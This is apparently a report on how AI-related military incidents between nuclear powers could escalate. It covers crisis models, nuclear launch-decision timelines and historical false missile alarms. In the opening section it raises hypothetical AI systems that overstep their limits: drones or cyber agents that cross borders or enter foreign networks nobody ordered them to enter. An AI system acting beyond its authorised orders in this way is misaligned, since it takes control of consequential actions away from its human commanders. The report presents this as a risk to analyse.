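# Crisis Committees, Deliberate Delay and Communication Channels for AI-Related Military Incidents Between Great Powers

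## AI-related military incidents and the ways they escalate

An AI-related military incident is an event in which the failure or use of an AI-enabled system causes one state to suspect, or to suffer, hostile action by another. The system may be a weapon, but more often it is supporting software, such as a program that analyzes satellite images, ranks possible targets or guards a computer network. These incidents matter most between great powers with nuclear weapons, chiefly the United States, Russia and China, because leaders who believe an attack has begun may have only minutes to respond. Governments have worked since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to keep mistakes from leading to war, but most of their experience comes from the Cold War and does not involve AI.

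### Three kinds of incident

A false or doubtful warning reports an attack that is not happening or that the evidence does not yet establish. In the best-known case, which Messmer (2025) describes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles in September 1983, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. That system long predates today's machine learning. Messmer worries about newer systems that use neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from data instead of following written rules. An operator sees the alarm but cannot easily reconstruct how the program arrived at it.

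Wrong target information is an error about what or whom a weapon is about to strike. Messmer notes that in 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft even though human operators were involved. Because the aircraft were friendly, no rival had cause to retaliate, as China or Russia might if the same error were made against one of their patrol aircraft.

An AI system can also act outside its orders. A drone might cross a border, an uncrewed vessel might ram a warship, or a cyber agent (software that carries out a chain of tasks on computer networks by itself) might break into a foreign system that nobody told it to enter. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes this danger in autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles that react to one another in ways neither side planned, and in automated replies to cyber attacks. A loose precedent from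 before AI occurred in December 1984, when a Soviet cruise missile went astray, flew over northern Norway and crashed in Finnish Lapland. *Beyond the Hotline* (Ury, 1985) listed the episode among the possible triggers of an accidental war.

### Early warning, decision support and nuclear command

Early warning means the satellites, radars and analysts that detect an attack and report it to leaders. It is part of nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, procedures and communications through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces. Errors in early warning are so dangerous because leaders can choose to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on the sensors' report alone, before any explosion confirms the attack.

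A decision-support system is software that sorts data, identifies targets or recommends actions to human decision-makers. According to Messmer, most military AI is of this type, and fully autonomous lethal weapons remain a fairly remote prospect. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) explains that commanders want such software most at the operational level of war, where they must combine a lot of information quickly.

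Qi Haotian writes that the United States and China have already built AI widely into weapons and support platforms, where it speeds up intelligence processing and shortens the path from spotting a target to firing on it. His chapter appears in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing. He is more cautious about whole theatres of war, where he says both countries are "exploring" software that merges intelligence from many sources and helps to allocate firepower. At the strategic level, he writes that AI sits at many points within large systems of people and machines, but he names no particular system in nuclear command. His claim about the strategic level is plausible, but outsiders have little means of checking it.

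Commercial AI companies have also moved into defence and intelligence work. In November 2024, Anthropic joined the data firm Palantir and Amazon Web Services to supply its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Meta opened its Llama models to national security users. In December, OpenAI agreed to work on air defence with the arms maker Anduril. Erskine and Miller, who report these agreements, infer that AI will soon contribute directly to decisions on whether to go to war. This remains a forecast, but it has some support because companies have reportedly tested tools that predict an adversary's aggression.

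A person makes the final decision when using a decision-support system, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken that safeguard. Human control, the requirement that a person and not a machine makes a decision to use force, can therefore be interpreted strictly or loosely, and states differ on what it demands. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not settle how much software may shape what those humans see. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic.

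### From a fault to a crisis

Melanie Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, offers a model of how such an incident unfolds. She wrote it for a long-running unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua, and it divides what she calls an AI-powered military crisis into four phases:

- Initiation: an AI-enabled military application fails, or a government uses one in a way that is provocative or dangerous, whether or not the government knows it.
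- Action: a military platform does something that the other state can observe.
- Effect: the action kills or injures people, or damages infrastructure, military forces or the natural environment.
- Response: the harmed state limits the damage at home, engages the military it holds responsible, or retaliates.

The response may also rely on AI-enabled platforms, which can fail or provoke the other side, so the fourth phase can restart the cycle.

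Sisson lists three technical failures that may start a crisis. The first is an ordinary fault, an error in the model that engineers can identify. The second is an error they can't identify, because the model is opaque or because someone has made it malicious. In the third, the natural world, including space, distorts the signal that the model receives, which is roughly what happened to the Soviet satellites in 1983. She also lists four government uses, which differ in two ways. A state may disrupt a function, for instance by corrupting data or flooding a system with it, or may destroy the function by cyber or physical means. It may do either intentionally, or accidentally and without authorisation.

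A drone that exceeds its orders falls under accidental or unauthorised use, so the model treats the incident as something a government did. It could equally be classed as a model error that nobody can identify. The difference is minor to engineers, but it is most of what the other government wants to know because it bears on whether anyone intended the act.

False warnings fit Sisson's model less well because its third phase consists of physical harm. A false warning changes what leaders believe, but it harms nobody until someone acts on it. The definition of an AI-related military incident therefore has to include hostile action that a state only suspects.

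Sun's objection, in a reply published with Sisson's essay, goes further. He asks for more technical detail, such as a log that separates errors people can understand from those they cannot, and argues that the model leaves out institutions and politics. He thinks crises usually grow out of misperception and deliberate or unintended behaviour among several actors, rather than from one machine failure or one side's act, and that no classification of faults will keep the peace without political trust and legal norms. The Suez crisis of 1956 gives this view some support. An American headquarters in Europe received several alarming reports together, each of which would have looked less serious in a quiet week. In one case, radar operators had mistaken a flock of swans for jets.

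Sisson concedes the point but says she built the model to be useful for discussion, "not to prove or to predict". That is a fair defence of a simplification, but the model lacks detail at the stage where a hasty reaction would occur. Her diagram shows "response" as a single box, although a response involves a leader, advisers, standing orders, a military with its own plans and perhaps a telephone line to the rival. How these work together determines whether an incident ends there or escalates.

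Sisson says there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any type of AI-powered crisis is, and Sun adds that data on real failures of military AI are too scarce to provide one. Colin Kahl, an American participant in the same exchange, points out that an observer can hardly tell whether a drone or satellite runs AI software. A state may therefore have to respond to an incident before it knows whether AI was involved.

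### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation and proposes a different remedy for each. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has described a way AI could set off each one. The table combines the two analyses, with CSET's in the last column.

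| Mechanism | What happens | Main remedy | How AI could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | One side knowingly steps up the conflict to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal | Deterrence, by threats of punishment and by visible defences | A state discovers that someone has compromised its AI, doubts that its key forces will work or survive, and escalates if war looks imminent |
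| Inadvertent | One side takes a step that it does not regard as escalatory, and the other side does | Clarity about each side's thresholds | Insecure, badly trained or misapplied AI feeds bad information into a decision |
| Accidental | Operators hit the wrong target or stray over a boundary, or leaders set poor rules or fail to keep discipline | Rules of engagement, training and firm command | An AI-enabled attack, or an attack on the rival's AI, causes failures that nobody foresaw |

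Inadvertent escalation can begin with a precautionary alert. One side puts its forces on alert, and the other interprets this as preparation for an attack and raises its own alert. The first side then has evidence that its caution was justified. Ury feared in 1985 that the growing sensitivity of Soviet and American warning systems would make such a spiral more likely.

The RAND and CSET definitions of inadvertent escalation do not fully match. If a leader retaliates against an attack that a faulty program falsely reported, the escalation is hard to call inadvertent on RAND's definition, since the leader knows that retaliation is a grave step. CSET would count it as inadvertent because bad information produced the decision. A broader definition covers both kinds of case by calling escalation inadvertent when a conflict grows because one side crosses a line that it did not know it was crossing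 or did not intend to cross. The example fits this definition because the leader intends to respond to a war, not to start one.

If a programming error causes a cyber agent to enter a rival's network, its owners will regard the intrusion as an accident, but the rival may see it as preparation for an attack. Xiao Qian, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, expects governments to mistake malfunctions for hostile intent more often as systems become more autonomous and harder to interpret.

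There is a serious argument that all this overstates the danger. A commentary from the think tank CNAS (2024) notes that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This record should temper any prediction that one stray drone will start a world war. It is less reassuring about false information, because a leader who orders retaliation on a false report has still authorised it. If leaders nearly always make the final choice, it matters a great deal what they know at that moment and how long they have to examine it.

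### What makes a situation a crisis

Most incidents never become crises. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, the political scientist Charles Hermann (1969) defined a crisis as a situation that, as decision makers see it, threatens their high-priority goals, leaves them little time before events change their options, and takes them by surprise. In June 1950, Harry Truman took from Sunday evening to Friday morning to commit American ground forces in Korea. Hermann counts that as a short time, but notes that the detection of a missile attack would leave far less.

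Hermann then varied the three properties to see how decisions would change. When the threat is high and the event is a surprise but time is ample, officials search widely for information and become open to new ideas. If time is short instead, they rely on incomplete analogies and their existing views of the country responsible, and they tend to overreact or underreact. Hermann illustrated these hypotheses with cases but did not claim to have proved them. If they hold, leaders would interpret an AI error attributed to a long-standing rival least charitably when they had the least chance to correct that interpretation.

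One of Hermann's combinations of threat, time and anticipation complicates the usual advice to prepare. When the threat is high and time is short but officials have expected the event, they probably have a plan ready and may carry it out almost by reflex. Hermann thought they would decide faster than in a true crisis. He cites the American airlift to Berlin in 1948, which General Lucius Clay had proposed in an earlier form months before the Soviet blockade stopped traffic. A plan made in advance can give officials more time or commit a government sooner, depending largely on whether it includes a pause.

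William Ury and Richard Smoke (1984) gave a similar description in *Beyond the hotline*, based on more practical work. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had asked them and other scholars at Harvard how Washington and Moscow might better control a nuclear crisis. They studied past confrontations and asked policymakers in both capitals what they would wish they had already discussed with the other side if a crisis were about to begin. They identified four features that make a crisis dangerous: little time to decide, high stakes, high uncertainty and few usable options. Time and stakes correspond to Hermann's short time and threat. Uncertainty and few options suit AI-related incidents better than surprise does, since a government may fully expect a drone incident one day and still not know, when one happens, whether the drone's action was ordered.

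Governments have three main ways to act on these features before a response becomes irreversible. A crisis committee is a small group of senior officials, standing or improvised, who advise the leader or act on the leader's behalf. It can look for options that one person under pressure would miss. Deliberate delay is a pause before an escalatory step, chosen at the time or required in advance, so that people can check the information. An incident channel is an agreed line through which one government notifies another of an incident and answers questions about it, such as the one for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. All three take time, so each must work within the decision window, which runs from the moment leaders have usable information to the last moment at which a given response is still possible.

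## The decision window: how much time leaders have

In a missile attack, the decision window is what remains of the flight time after everyone except the leader has done their part. The calculation is a subtraction:

*decision window = flight time − detection and assessment − convening and briefing − sending the order and launching*

Distance and speed determine the flight time. The other three terms depend on equipment, procedures and people, so governments can change them.

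### The calculation for a missile attack

Blair (2019), a former launch officer for America's land-based Minuteman missiles, set out a minute-by-minute schedule for a Russian land-based missile attack on the United States in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*. About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust. By minute 4, early-warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the threat. If confidence is medium or high, officials alert the president and bring whichever advisers they can reach into a conference call, which takes until about minute 9. The head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces, then spends a minute explaining the threat and the possible responses.

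The president can think and consult from minute 10 to minute 17. The president then uses a set of codes to prove his or her identity to the Pentagon, where staff send out the launch order by about minute 20. Missile crews take two more minutes to authenticate the order and prepare their weapons. The missiles then take five minutes to leave their silos, until minute 27, when the first Russian warheads could land.

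The table also applies Blair's steps to a missile fired from a nearby submarine. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) estimates that such a missile could strike in as little as 10 to 15 minutes, and the table uses 15 minutes.

| Minutes | Land-based missile | Nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 | 15 |
| Detection and assessment | −4 | −4 |
| Convening and briefing | −6 | −6 |
| Sending the order and launching | −10 | −10 |
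| Left for the decision | 7 | −5 |

If the land-based warheads take 30 minutes to arrive, the window grows from 7 minutes to 10. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) similarly estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

The negative result for the submarine means that the American missiles could not all leave their silos before the warheads landed, even if the president decided instantly. Officials might save time by skipping steps, for instance if Strategic Command telephoned the president without assembling a conference. If only the first American launch has to happen before the warheads land, the result rises to zero, which still leaves no time to think. The submarine might also target the president instead of the silos. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons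 Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) identifies an attack on national leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, carried out the study on Congress's orders.

Published estimates of the window vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes, but it subtracts only the time needed to launch, which it puts at two minutes for a land-based missile and twelve for one on a submarine. Warning, briefing and deliberation must all fit into the remaining time. The nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks the president would have "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, he starts from the same thirty-minute flight as Blair but assumes that the other steps take up more of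 it. Outsiders cannot easily settle that disagreement because some details of the procedure are classified.

The subtraction also makes the process look more orderly than it would be. Chambers and colleagues explain that American analysts look for confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. On Blair's schedule, the ground radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already deliberating. The last few minutes of the window are therefore more useful than the first, because a president who decides at minute 11 may be relying on satellites alone, while one who waits until minute 16 should also have the radar result.

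### Launch on warning

These few minutes limit only a leader who wants to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads land. The reason to launch so early is that missiles in silos cannot move. According to Chambers and colleagues, a state faces this choice when it has warning that some of its nuclear weapons are under threat, cannot move them to safety, and can still use them before they are lost. American silo missiles meet all three conditions, but submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can fly elsewhere with enough warning.

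A president who waited could lose most of the silo missiles but would still be able to retaliate. Even on Blair's schedule, American submarines start firing at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have exploded, and bombers follow 8 to 12 hours after the attack began. Waiting would therefore give the president hours or days to find out what had happened, who was responsible and what response made sense. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, likewise contrasts launch on warning, which may leave only minutes, with other scenarios in which leaders may have days or weeks.

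That longer window depends on communications as well as weapons, because a surviving submarine is of no use if nobody can order it to fire. Chambers and colleagues point out that a president who expects to die, or to lose contact with the forces, may feel pressure to give the order early. The United States tries to reduce that pressure with a legal line of succession, airborne command posts and a minimal communications network meant to work after a nuclear attack.

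Some nuclear decisions have longer windows from the start. Chambers and colleagues expect that if an adversary used one nuclear weapon in a regional war, the United States would feel pressure to respond within hours or a few days, to deter another strike, keep its military position from worsening and hold its alliances together. That window would have no precise end. They also warn that a president can err by acting too late, for instance by doubting a correct warning that more strikes are coming.

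Experts have long disagreed about whether to keep the option to launch on warning. According to a history by the National Security Archive (2019), the science adviser Richard Garwin thought it could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, condemned it in the *Washington Post*. Supporters reason that an attacker gains less from hitting silos that may already be empty. But *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that quick launch is no longer necessary for deterrence, because most American nuclear weapons are on submarines that such an attack could not reach.

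Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the option, although they think the circumstances in which a president would use it are unlikely to arise. They based this on 33 interviews, a workshop and two tabletop exercises, and acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective. The interviewees included retired heads of Strategic Command and other current and former officials, who know the system well but may be inclined to defend it. The study does show that the seven-minute window is partly a matter of choice, because it exists so that a state can fire its silo missiles before they are destroyed.

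### American, Russian and Chinese postures

The United States keeps the ability to launch on warning but, according to Chambers and colleagues, successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it for deterrence. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, writes more bluntly that the country "employs a launch on warning policy". Part of this disagreement is about wording, since a president can have an option without a plan that assumes its use. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, surveyed the same dispute about both the United States and Russia, in which critics alleged that the countries' capabilities amounted to policies in practice and defenders answered that the capabilities served deterrence.

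There is less public evidence about Russia. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) groups it with the United States as a country that uses two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before authorizing retaliation. Russia also inherited Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, designed to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership. In principle, such a system could lengthen the window, because leaders who trust it do not have to fire early to be sure of retaliating. But it also adds automation where a mistake would be hardest to correct.

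China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but the Pentagon believes it is moving towards something like launch on warning. The Pentagon's annual report of December 2025, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, calls this an "early warning counterstrike" capability. According to the passages that Korda quotes, Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the alert in time for China to fire before the warheads explode.

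If those figures are right, China's warning system takes about as long as the American one, for which Blair allows four minutes. There is no public information on how long Chinese leaders would need to meet, decide and send an order, so outsiders cannot calculate how much time would be left. The Pentagon also thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear forces through commercial satellite images, has not found enough evidence to confirm this. If the Pentagon is right, China now has more weapons that it could lose by waiting to launch.

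China's own account is vaguer. In a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the government wrote that it was improving early warning, command and control, and "rapid response", along with the survivability of its nuclear forces. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that this stops short of confirming the Pentagon's claim. According to the Pentagon, China tested several missiles in quick succession in December 2024. The tests suggest that China can launch missiles rapidly from a group of silos, but they do not show when it would choose to do so.

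Chinese officials rejected the American report. On 23 December 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman repeated the promise of no first use and said that China kept its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security required. He accused Washington of retelling an old story as a pretext, according to CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Nuclear Weapon* (2025). Two days later, a defence ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *Defense ministry denounces US report hyping 'China military threat'* (2025) objected to the report as interference in China's internal affairs. The same spokesman restated China's nuclear policy in February 2026 (China Daily, 2026).

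A promise of no first use does not settle how China would respond to a warning of a nuclear attack, since a government could count launching in response to the warning as retaliation. If the warning was false, that government would have used nuclear weapons first without knowing it.

### Conventional strikes and cyber intrusions

In conventional targeting, the window usually closes when the target moves or hides. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before circling American drones could find and destroy them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a military analysis that called this cycle a "90-second war", although it went on for months. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, an average of about one every four minutes.

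That average does not measure how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many teams worked at once and some of the analysis would have taken place well before a strike. The Pentagon did use AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, according to Scharre and Depp (2026) in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*.

The short window applies to the side that is firing. If an American drone struck a Chinese patrol boat by mistake, the officer controlling the drone might have had minutes to act, but Beijing would usually have hours or days to decide how to respond. The boat would already be lost, and most of China's forces would be in no immediate danger. Fear of a second strike could shorten that time considerably.

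A cyber intrusion has no flight time. Security software can block an intruder or retaliate within seconds, while investigators may need days to establish who was responsible and longer to work out why. The Pentagon's China report describes how state-sponsored hackers infected 200,000 devices worldwide, including home and office routers, creating a network that can hide where an operation began. The report also notes that an intruder who enters a network to spy can later use the same access for an attack. A victim who discovers the intrusion may therefore not know whether it was meant for spying or for an attack.

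Many cyber attacks would not force a government to respond quickly. The Pentagon's example is the disruption of a natural gas pipeline for days to weeks. A government that lets software strike back immediately gives up time it could have used to investigate.

Networks for nuclear warning and command are an exception. Chambers and colleagues raise the possibility that an outsider could hack the American missile-warning system and feed it false information. Leaders would then have only a few minutes to answer a question that normally takes investigators days.

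### Does AI shorten the window?

The argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI allows a state to detect and assess a threat, and to prepare possible responses, more quickly.
2. Rival states adopt similar systems because they are afraid of being slower.
3. Governments use the time they save to act sooner, not to deliberate longer.
4. Leaders on all sides therefore end up with less time to decide.

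There is broad agreement that AI can speed up assessment, but less on how much it already has. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists in nuclear and AI policy. They understood that the United States already uses older, rule-based AI to combine early-warning data from several command centres. Shanahan, by contrast, wrote later that year that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He was most likely thinking of newer systems that learn from data. Higgins doubts that such systems would be reliable, since there are no real nuclear wars for them to learn from.

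Rivals are plainly competing over military AI in general, but the evidence of competition is weaker for nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon. Suspicion might still produce a race even if little has been automated. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that states would assume a rival had already connected its warning systems to automatic launch.

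The third premise is more controversial. Some workshop participants feared "unintended decision time compression", in which rapid analysis encourages leaders to decide quickly. Shanahan thinks the dangers of much faster nuclear timelines probably outweigh the benefits of AI. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the US National Security Council, is more hopeful. He suggested in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that faster detection could give a president more time to choose between attacking and waiting out the enemy's strike. Higgins agrees that AI could provide more time but warns that states may lose it by rushing to automate.

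AI could lengthen the decision window by speeding up assessment. The missile's flight time would stay the same, so every minute saved on assessment would become available for the decision. If AI halved detection and assessment in Blair's schedule from four minutes to two, the president would have nine minutes to decide instead of seven (27 − 2 − 6 − 10 = 9).

Even that gain is a generous estimate, because a satellite needs about a minute to detect the exhaust however good the software is. Faster assessment also does not shorten the five minutes that officials spend reaching the president and the advisers. For the nearby submarine, the same gain changes the time left for a decision from minus five minutes to minus three, so AI could make assessment much faster and still leave no time to decide.

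AI Frontiers argues that physics offers less protection than this suggests, because AI also helps to guide hypersonic gliders. These weapons ride a rocket to high speed and then manoeuvre towards the target. They don't fly much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but they can avoid sensors and come closer before anyone detects them. AI Frontiers says this cuts the decision time to less than ten minutes. That may overstate the change, because it starts from a traditional window of 15 to 30 minutes that includes the time to verify the attack, while on Blair's schedule an ordinary missile already leaves the president only seven minutes. A satellite could also still see the rocket that launches the glider, so leaders are more likely to lose radar confirmation and the ability to predict the target than the first warning of a launch.

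Shanahan describes a more serious danger to the longer window. If AI let a rival find submarines at sea or mobile missile launchers on land, leaders could lose confidence that these weapons would survive an attack. They would then have a reason to fire them early too, and a decision that might have taken days could have to be made in minutes. This could happen even if no one used AI in nuclear command. Chambers and colleagues judged submarines on patrol highly survivable in 2019, so on the evidence they had, this danger had not yet arisen.

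For nuclear command systems, the dispute is over the third premise, that governments will use the saved time to act sooner. The subtraction gives the time available but can't predict how people will use it. Suppose AI saves two minutes, but Strategic Command then asks for a decision at minute 15 instead of minute 17. The president is back to seven minutes. Or suppose the deadline stays the same, but a confident display persuades the president to decide after three minutes. The president then uses only three of the nine minutes available.

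Official statements do not make clear whether AI would help the president receive information earlier or give an order earlier. According to Shanahan, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". The 2025 workshop found no agreed American guidance for judging such uses of AI or comparing them with other ways of gaining time. The comparison matters because halving the assessment time saves at most two minutes, while a president willing to wait for the warheads to land can gain hours.

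## False alarms and wrong targets: how errors were caught

The United States, the Soviet Union and later Russia all received false warnings of missile attack, and in the best-known cases officials recognised the error within minutes. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 have the fullest public record, which includes memos, logs and audits. The public evidence on the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 comes mostly from what participants said later.

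### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed the same attack. The data came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system.

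Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos written that month. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that the display did not match the data on their direct lines from the sensors. The radars were working normally and had detected no missiles, and the infrared satellites had detected no launches. On a conference call, the command centres judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

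*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that ten fighters had already taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, and Kimball (2019) say that bomber and missile forces did. Another National Security Archive posting reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown wanted to show that the system had worked, so his memo is stronger evidence of what the sensors detected than of how calmly people reacted.

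The National Security Archive explains that software for testing NORAD's computers had passed into the live display, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but there was no money for one until afterwards. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), puts the cost of the new off-site test facility at $16 million.

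The next serious fault came on 3 June 1980. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. That day, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, many more. The duty controller sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

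*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee, lists three clues that exposed the error. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Staff recognized the error within minutes but needed longer to stop the reaction. According to a NORAD log in *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), the last conference ended about half an hour after the first threatening numbers appeared. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

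On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault and produced another false attack warning. SAC's crews started their engines again, but this time the conference lasted only about two minutes.

When SAC first telephoned on 3 June, NORAD's staff could see nothing wrong because they had no display of what their own system was sending. NORAD then installed one and changed the format of the test message. New orders also required SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data before alerting crews.

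One of these alarms may have nearly reached President Carter. The account comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, which the National Security Archive quotes. Gates says he heard it from Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him with a report of 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, Odom reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates this to November 1979, Kimball to 3 June 1980. Because the story is second-hand and its date is uncertain, it can't support a minute-by-minute reconstruction of either alarm.

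### How often warnings needed checking

Officers assessed doubtful warnings in three kinds of conference, each involving more senior people than the last. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences held in 1979 and the first half of 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | Number in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at four command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats |
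| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

Possible threats came up about eight times a month. Many had physical causes, because satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch, as these had to be, also reacted to other sources of heat. Equipment faults were rarer. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that they caused two or three false messages a year, but nobody had kept records of these messages before June 1980.

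Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned the chip and the test scenario. Another began on 3 October 1979, when a west coast radar wrongly identified a spent rocket falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. The fourth followed a real Soviet launch in March 1980. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that the possible landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, when tracking showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

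GAO lists a fifth such conference for the alarm of 6 June 1980. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, says the response stayed below that level, which supports the senators' count.

### Petrov in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket in 1995

Sunlight on clouds caused the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced. The new satellite system first reported one American missile, then four more. By his own later account, Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors and was far from certain. He reported a malfunction because he thought the United States would hardly begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and because he did not fully trust the system. Missiles would have needed time to come over the horizon, so Soviet ground radars could not check the warning immediately, but they later detected nothing.

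Petrov's reasoning worked because the false attack did not look like a real one. The same reasoning would have failed in 1979, because programmers had designed that scenario to resemble a real attack, and only the sensors could show that it was false. A neural network trained on simulated attacks might produce equally plausible false alarms, so an operator's sense of what an attack should look like would be a weak check on it.

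On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was a scientific rocket for studying the northern lights, but on radar it resembled an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The warning went up the chain to President Boris Yeltsin. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though his remark is not evidence that anyone at the top of the government came close to ordering a launch.

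### The rule of two independent sensors

Hart and Goldwater call the American rule of confirming an attack with both infrared satellites and radar "dual phenomenology" and describe it as a fundamental feature of the warning system.

The rule works because the two sensors are prone to different errors. Sunlight can look like rocket exhaust to a satellite, but it gives a radar no solid object to track. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. A warning satellite would have shown no launches, because the moon does not produce the heat of hundreds of rocket engines.

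Readings from two sensors can match and still lead people to the wrong conclusion. A satellite would detect a scientific rocket's heat and a radar would detect its solid body, so both would correctly identify it as a rocket, but neither could show who launched it or why. The missing Norwegian notice mattered so much in 1995 because it contained that information.

Two sensors are also not enough if their data later pass through the same equipment, because the check has to be independent all the way from the sensor to the screen. In November 1979 and June 1980 the sensors were right, and the errors arose in the computers and communications that handled their data. Officers caught the errors because some sensor data reached SAC and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD.

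Disagreement between computers can help reveal errors. Different numbers at different command posts were one of the clues that exposed the faulty chip. In 1985, GAO criticised NORAD's computers and those at other command posts for not processing data identically. The concern was reasonable, because commanders who see different numbers may become confused. But if every command post used the same AI model, all of them might display the same error, with no disagreement to reveal it.

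### What a second alarm adds

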